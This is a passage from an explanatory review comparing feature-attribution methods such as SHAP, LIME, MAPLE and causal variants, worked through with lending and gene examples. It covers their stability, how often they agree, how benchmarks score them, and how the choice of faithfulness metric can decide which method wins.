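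DASH gave every applicant a stable top reason, with ties among the income features in 12% of cases. But a single average of 25 models produces only one result for each applicant, so the researchers would need to compare it with the average of another 25 models to test its stability.

A tie may also be the wrong answer for the applicant. Suppose the bank's model is f = x₂, which uses only income, but half of all retrained models would use only schooling. For a rejected applicant who scores −1 on both, DASH attributes half of her low score to each feature, although no value for schooling could have changed this bank's decision. Under the bank's own model, the reason is low income, which is definite and reproducible. If the bank wants a reason that would also stay the same after retraining, it could decide using the average of many models. The explanation would then be stable and would describe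 the model that rejected her.

The same distinction applies to fairness audits. Caraker and colleagues say that a SHAP audit for proxy discrimination is a coin flip when a proxy, such as postcode, is collinear with an equally important feature. Their claim applies when each auditor trains a new model, but not when an auditor examines the model the lender uses.

A tie is more useful to a biologist choosing which of two correlated genes to study. It means retraining could reverse their order, so she shouldn't treat the higher-ranked gene as the better candidate. If she can afford only one experiment, she can choose the gene that is cheaper to test or has more support from earlier research.

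Naming the group can also work when its members measure nearly the same thing. A doctor loses little if perimeter and area are reported together as "the size of the cell nuclei". Grouping works less well for income and debt, because an applicant who can either work more hours or pay off a loan needs to know which would help more. A tie between the two attributions doesn't mean that both actions would help equally.

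## What comparison studies have found

Most of the experiments described so far were run by the inventors of one of the competing methods. Michiels and colleagues, for example, designed the benchmark on which their method beat causal Shapley values, and Ng and colleagues ran the tests in which their method, Causal SHAP, narrowly led. Independent researchers have less reason to choose a favourable dataset or metric, but they have mostly compared older methods, such as SHAP and LIME, by how stable the attributions are, how well the methods agree, or how close the attributions come to a known truth.

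### Stability when the method is rerun

Kernel SHAP and LIME both rely on random sampling, so running either one twice on the same prediction gives slightly different attributions. Patel (2026) measured this variation in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest once on 12 features from American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel then explained the model's predictions for 120 people, running Kernel SHAP three times and LIME five times for each person.

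A rerun on unchanged data typically shifted the attribution to age by 0.09% of the total attribution under SHAP and 0.44% under LIME. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

Patel mainly studied the effect of rounding ages into bins before the model receives them. One of the six schemes used three bins of equal width and replaced every age below 41.3 with 29.2. Across the schemes, LIME's attributions to age varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from run to run as SHAP's, but rounding changed SHAP's attributions 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. With three equal-width bins, the median change was 5.2% of the total attribution for SHAP and 1.2% for LIME. Rounding barely affected the feature rankings, and the median overlap between the top three features before and after rounding was 100% under both methods.

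SHAP's larger response is not necessarily a fault, because the model's input has changed and its explanation should change too. Patel shows that Kernel SHAP gives the same attributions it would give if the original model and background data used the rounded ages. Under the efficiency axiom, any change in the difference between the prediction and the average prediction must change the SHAP values, whereas the intercept in LIME's regression can absorb it.

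LIME's greater variation between runs may be due largely to sample size. Each SHAP explanation used 1,500 coalitions with 40 background records, or about 60,000 altered records, while each LIME explanation used 5,000. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so giving LIME twelve times as many records would cut its variation by a factor of about 3.5, which is in the middle of the reported range. SHAP also had a fairly easy task, since 12 features have only 4,096 coalitions. Patel acknowledges that the two methods did not have equal budgets.

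### Stability when the model changes

In a smaller test on 60 people, Patel trained a second forest on rounded ages. The attribution to age typically changed by 2.0% of the total under SHAP and 0.7% under LIME, but these figures combine the effects of retraining and rounding. Most of the evidence about retraining alone comes from Caraker and colleagues, who were testing their own theory in the 77-dataset survey and related experiments. In one simulation, they compared two modes of Tree SHAP, which they label marginal and interventional. When the coefficients of two collinear features differed by 0.1, the flip rate was 48% in the marginal mode and 34% in the interventional mode.

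A low flip rate would not prove that the attributions were right. Suppose the lender replaces f = x₂, which uses only income, with f = x₁, which uses only schooling. For the applicant who scores 1 on both features, the marginal Shapley value for schooling rises from 0 to 1 and the value for income falls from 1 to 0. A rule that ignores the model and gives every feature ½ does not change, just as an alphabetical ranking would not, but it misdescribes both models.

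In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with their own stability metric, the Explanation Reliability Index. (Poushali Sengupta also led the work on ExCIR.) The index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between an explanation before and after a small change. The change can be input noise, a redundant feature, further training or a shift in the data. A related version compares explanations at successive time steps.

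In one test, an explanation that never changed got a perfect score of 1 for stability over time, but a linear model trained on its top features explained none of the variation in the outcome. Multiplying each feature by its gradient gave an explanation that scored only 0.21 for stability, but its top features explained 87% of the variation. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. The second result counts against "necessary", because the most useful explanation in the test was also the least stable, and an explanation should change over time if the inputs do.

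### An axiom about redundant features

The index's second axiom concerns collinearity. As one feature becomes a closer copy of another, merging the two and explaining the prediction again should give an explanation that approaches the original with the copy's attribution deleted.

The test discards credit when it deletes one copy's attribution. Take f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are near-copies with an average of 0 and both equal 1. SHAP gives each feature 1. The merged feature has a value of 2 and gets an attribution of 2, but the test compares this with the 1 that x₁ had before, not with the sum of the two old attributions, which is also 2. As written, the test penalizes any method whose attributions add up to the prediction, unless the deleted copy's attribution was zero.

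Sengupta and colleagues applied the index to brain recordings, movement data from smartphones and Norwegian electricity demand, using ten random seeds. For redundancy, SHAP's Δ was 0.91, 0.76 and 0.98 on the three datasets, and Δ for integrated gradients ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. Their own method, MCIR, had a Δ of zero for every kind of change on every dataset, which they say holds by construction.

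That result is hard to reconcile with MCIR's formula. The numerator is the information that a feature adds about the outcome beyond its correlated neighbours. The denominator is that same amount plus all the information that the feature and its neighbours carry together. Two exact copies add nothing to each other, so both score 0. If the analyst deletes one, the other no longer has a copy among its neighbours, and its score can rise to ½, which is the formula's maximum, although the paper describes scores approaching 1. MCIR should therefore fail the redundancy test too.

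There are also reasons to be cautious about other figures. One of SHAP's reported Δ values is −0.29, but an average distance cannot be negative. Random attributions had a smaller Δ over time than SHAP or integrated gradients on all three datasets, so they appeared more reliable than either method on this measure.

### Agreement between methods

Two methods that use the Shapley formula can give very different explanations of the same model. In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) trained models to predict whether a chemical compound is active against a protein. They used ten proteins, each with 1,305 to 3,858 active compounds and an equal number of randomly chosen compounds that they presumed inactive. Each compound had 2,048 yes-or-no features describing small arrangements of atoms.

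They repeated the training on ten random splits of the data for each protein, using four kinds of model. For each model they compared Kernel SHAP with a method designed for that type of model:

| Model | Compared with Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|
| random forest | Tree SHAP |
| neural network | DeepSHAP |
| support vector machine, radial kernel | SVERAD |
| support vector machine, Tanimoto kernel | SVETA |

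Lamens and Bajorath found little agreement between the two explanations of each model, even though the models were highly accurate. They recommend checking any attribution against an alternative method. Bajorath had helped develop SVERAD and SVETA, so only part of the comparison is independent.

The random-forest result is the easiest to interpret because Lamens and Bajorath ran Tree SHAP in the mode that calculates marginal Shapley values exactly. Kernel SHAP estimates the same values from a sample of coalitions. If both methods use the same background data, their results should converge as the sample grows, so any disagreement is estimation error in Kernel SHAP, and the Tree SHAP values are more reliable. Large errors are unsurprising with 2,048 features, which have about 10⁶¹⁶ coalitions. For the support vector machines, the methods may also differ in how they treat missing features, in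 which case more sampling would not make their results agree.

Some disagreements come from the choice of value function or baseline rather than from sampling. Sarpong and Commey point out that marginal and conditional Shapley values can differ by an arbitrary factor when two features are perfectly correlated. If f = x₂ + 0.01x₁ and both features equal 1, schooling (x₁) gets 0.01 under the marginal value function and 0.505 under the conditional one. They also cite a study of integrated gradients in which an all-zero baseline and an average baseline gave most features opposite signs for the same prediction.

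### XAI-Bench and MAPLE

With simulated data, researchers can calculate the correct answer and measure how close each method comes to it. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released XAI-Bench, a library for this purpose, in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* and tested existing methods, including SHAPR, the conditional Shapley estimator of Aas and colleagues.

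They also included MAPLE, which *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations (2018)* introduced. MAPLE trains an ensemble of decision trees and treats training records that often end up in the same leaves as the input as its neighbours. It then fits a linear regression that gives these neighbours the most weight, and the coefficients are the explanation. In the inventors' own tests on a support vector machine, MAPLE was more accurate than LIME for very small changes to the input on every dataset but one, where there was no significant difference. For larger changes, MAPLE did better on four datasets, and LIME did better on the three with the most features.

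The table shows four of XAI-Bench's metrics, averaged over ten trials, for a neural network whose features all had pairwise correlations of 0.5.

| Metric | Random | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match with true Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.530 | −0.014 |
| faithfulness | 0.002 | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.000 |
| remove and retrain | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.365 |
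| infidelity (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

The first row shows the correlation between a method's attributions and the exact conditional Shapley values. Faithfulness here is the correlation between the attributions and the change in output when the analyst replaces each feature in turn, given the others. For the third metric, the analyst removes the top-ranked features and retrains the model. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of small random changes to the input.

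SHAPR scores best on the first three metrics and MAPLE on the last, infidelity. Each method's clearest win is on a metric that favors it. The first metric uses conditional Shapley values as its reference, and these are what SHAPR estimates. Infidelity treats attributions as slopes, which suits MAPLE because its coefficients are slopes, whereas a Shapley value is a contribution. For example, if f = x₂, where x₂ is income, and an applicant's income is 0.5 above average, the marginal Shapley value of income is 0.5 but the slope is 1. Raising income by 0.2 raises the score by 0.2, which is exactly the change multiplied by the slope. Multiplying the change by the Shapley value gives 0.1, so the metric records an error even though the Shapley value is correct.

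L2X, which selects features by how informative they are about the output, is another reason to doubt the last row. It ranks second there, although its attributions are almost uncorrelated with the reference in both of the first two rows.

The best-performing method can also depend on the dataset. Liu and colleagues simulated a dataset of wine ratings with 11 features and explained a decision tree. SHAPR again came closest to the true Shapley values, with a score of 0.945. On the remove-and-retrain test it came last, scoring 0.549 against 0.698 for random attributions and 0.818 for MAPLE. Retraining is a poor test when features are correlated, as Liu and colleagues note, because the remaining features can make up for a removed one, as in LOCO.

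Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods using XAI-Bench. They found that MAPLE outperformed Shapley-based methods under high correlation, and that correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. All the methods got worse as the number of features grew, especially LIME, and exact calculations became infeasible beyond ten features. The conference abstract gives no figures and doesn't specify which metric MAPLE did better on or whether the five methods included a conditional one such as SHAPR.

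The 2021 results make the finding plausible, at least for some metrics. As the correlation increased, LIME's faithfulness fell by as much as 90%, while MAPLE's stayed fairly steady on two of the simulated datasets, possibly because MAPLE fits its regression to real records, whereas marginal SHAP and LIME also use unrealistic combinations of features. But MAPLE did much worse when the model was a decision tree, and its regression coefficients could become erratic if two features were near-duplicates. Even if MAPLE performs better, it would be of little use to an applicant who wants contributions that add up to her score, because its slopes don't sum to that score.

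### Whose truth is it?

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) also tested SHAP, SHAPR, LIME and MAPLE against known correct attributions, but defined these differently. They used additive models, which sum a separate term for each feature or group of features, and derived the correct attributions from those terms.

The choice of ground truth can reverse the result. In the lending example, f = x₂ has no schooling term, so schooling should get 0 if the truth is defined by the model's formula. Marginal SHAP's 0 is then correct and SHAPR's 0.4 is wrong. If the truth is defined by conditional Shapley values, as in XAI-Bench, the reverse is true. Neither experiment can settle whether marginal or conditional values are better, because each assumes an answer when it defines the truth.

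Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this problem by judging each importance score against its own target. Their simulations include redundant pairs, in which both features affect the outcome through their average, and proxies, which are correlated with a feature that matters but have no effect themselves. The correct scores can be calculated by hand. For a linear model with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, they are:

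| Feature | Alone | LOCO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| either member of a redundant pair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| a feature with a proxy | 1 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| its proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.41 |
| an irrelevant feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column shows how much of the outcome's variance each feature explains on its own. The last column uses the Shapley formula to divide the explained variance among the features. If a benchmark tested only whether a method gives zero to features with no effect, the proxy's 0.41 would count as a mistake, although it is the correct Shapley value. LOCO would score better on that benchmark, even though it gives only 0.05 to a feature that does affect the outcome but belongs to a redundant pair.

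Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared prediction methods while holding the importance scores fixed. They tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, against three kinds of boosted trees and an elastic net. The foundation models make predictions for a new table by using its records as context, without further training. The researchers had developed none of these methods. They simulated 48 scenarios 50 times each, varying the number of records (200 or 1,000), the number of features (10 or 50), the correlation (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the relation between the features and the outcome (four types).

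The foundation models did best at recovering the importance of each feature on its own. When the relation was nonlinear, they identified 91–94% of the features with non-zero importance, compared with 77–85% for boosted trees. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, because the boosted trees had only one feature but reused settings chosen for the full set.

For LOCO, the foundation models' rankings were moderately better, with rank correlations of 0.81–0.82 against 0.74–0.78 on the same nonlinear problems. For Shapley importance, which the researchers tested only with ten features, there was almost no difference. Better predictions did not always lead to better importance scores, and the one clear exception occurred under high correlation. With 1,000 records, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome that depended only on interactions, LOCO identified 67% and 57% of the important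 features with the two foundation models, but an average of 75% with boosted trees.

### The missing tests of causal methods

No independent study appears to have compared any of the causal attribution methods with other methods, and the same is true of ExCIR, Corr-SHAP, DFI and DASH. Any claim that one of these newer methods is superior therefore rests on experiments by the researchers who developed it or by researchers promoting a different method. SHAPR is the main correlation-aware method that independent researchers have tested against others.

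*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) belongs to the second group. It compares SHAP and the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues with its own method, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI). In its main example, a bank rejects all women outright but checks men's credit scores and rejects those with bad credit. Alice has bad credit, but the bank never checked her score, so her gender is the reason she was rejected.

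SHAP attributes Alice's rejection about equally to her sex and her bad credit. Suppose the model approves only men with good credit, half of applicants are men, half have good credit, and the two are independent. The average approval rate is then ¼. Learning either fact about Alice lowers it to 0, and learning the other then changes nothing. Each feature therefore gets ½ (0 − ¼) + ½ (0 − 0) = −⅛. Causal Shapley values are the same here because neither feature causes the other.

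PCI ranks gender above credit by holding fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check, which requires a causal model of the bank's procedure. A bank that checked credit first and then rejected the remaining women would make identical decisions, but Alice would be rejected because of her credit. SHAP cannot distinguish the two banks because it uses only the inputs and the decision. The example shows that PCI can be used to answer a question about the procedure, but not that SHAP describes the decision rule incorrectly. Urbaniak and colleagues also report that PCI gave the expected verdict in all ten checks on a synthetic model they designed themselves.

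### How the metric can pick the winner

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so researchers who agree that an explanation should be faithful to the model can still disagree about which one is more faithful. The criteria are infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The last two apply to explanations that list features. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's score is lost when only the listed features are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when the listed features are removed, so higher is better.

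The last two can conflict. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 0.9 probability of default for an applicant with a low income, high debt and a short credit history, and the debt is especially risky in combination with the short history. The analyst removes a feature by replacing it with a typical value.

| Reason given | Score with only this feature | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
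|---|---|---|---|---|
| low income | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high debt | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Low income is the better explanation by sufficiency, but high debt is better by comprehensiveness. An explanation method that tended to pick low income would therefore win a sufficiency benchmark and lose a comprehensiveness benchmark on the same model and data.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these criteria differ because "faithful" leaves several choices open. The evaluator has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. They do not think one set of choices suits every purpose. User ratings would add another criterion. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts rated joint-marginal Shapley values the clearest of the versions they saw, although this version produces especially unrealistic records.

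Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to the notices in which American lenders tell applicants why they were rejected. One US bank has proposed choosing the reasons by their Shapley values relative to a fixed baseline. For a notice of a given length, this means choosing the list of reasons with the highest average contribution. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the choices behind this procedure but leaves others unresolved.

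The choice can matter a great deal to the applicant. If the lender in the example rejects anyone with a score above 0.6, reducing her debt to a typical level would lower her score to 0.5 and get her the loan. A notice chosen by sufficiency would name her income instead, but raising her income to a typical level would leave her score at 0.8, and she would still be rejected.
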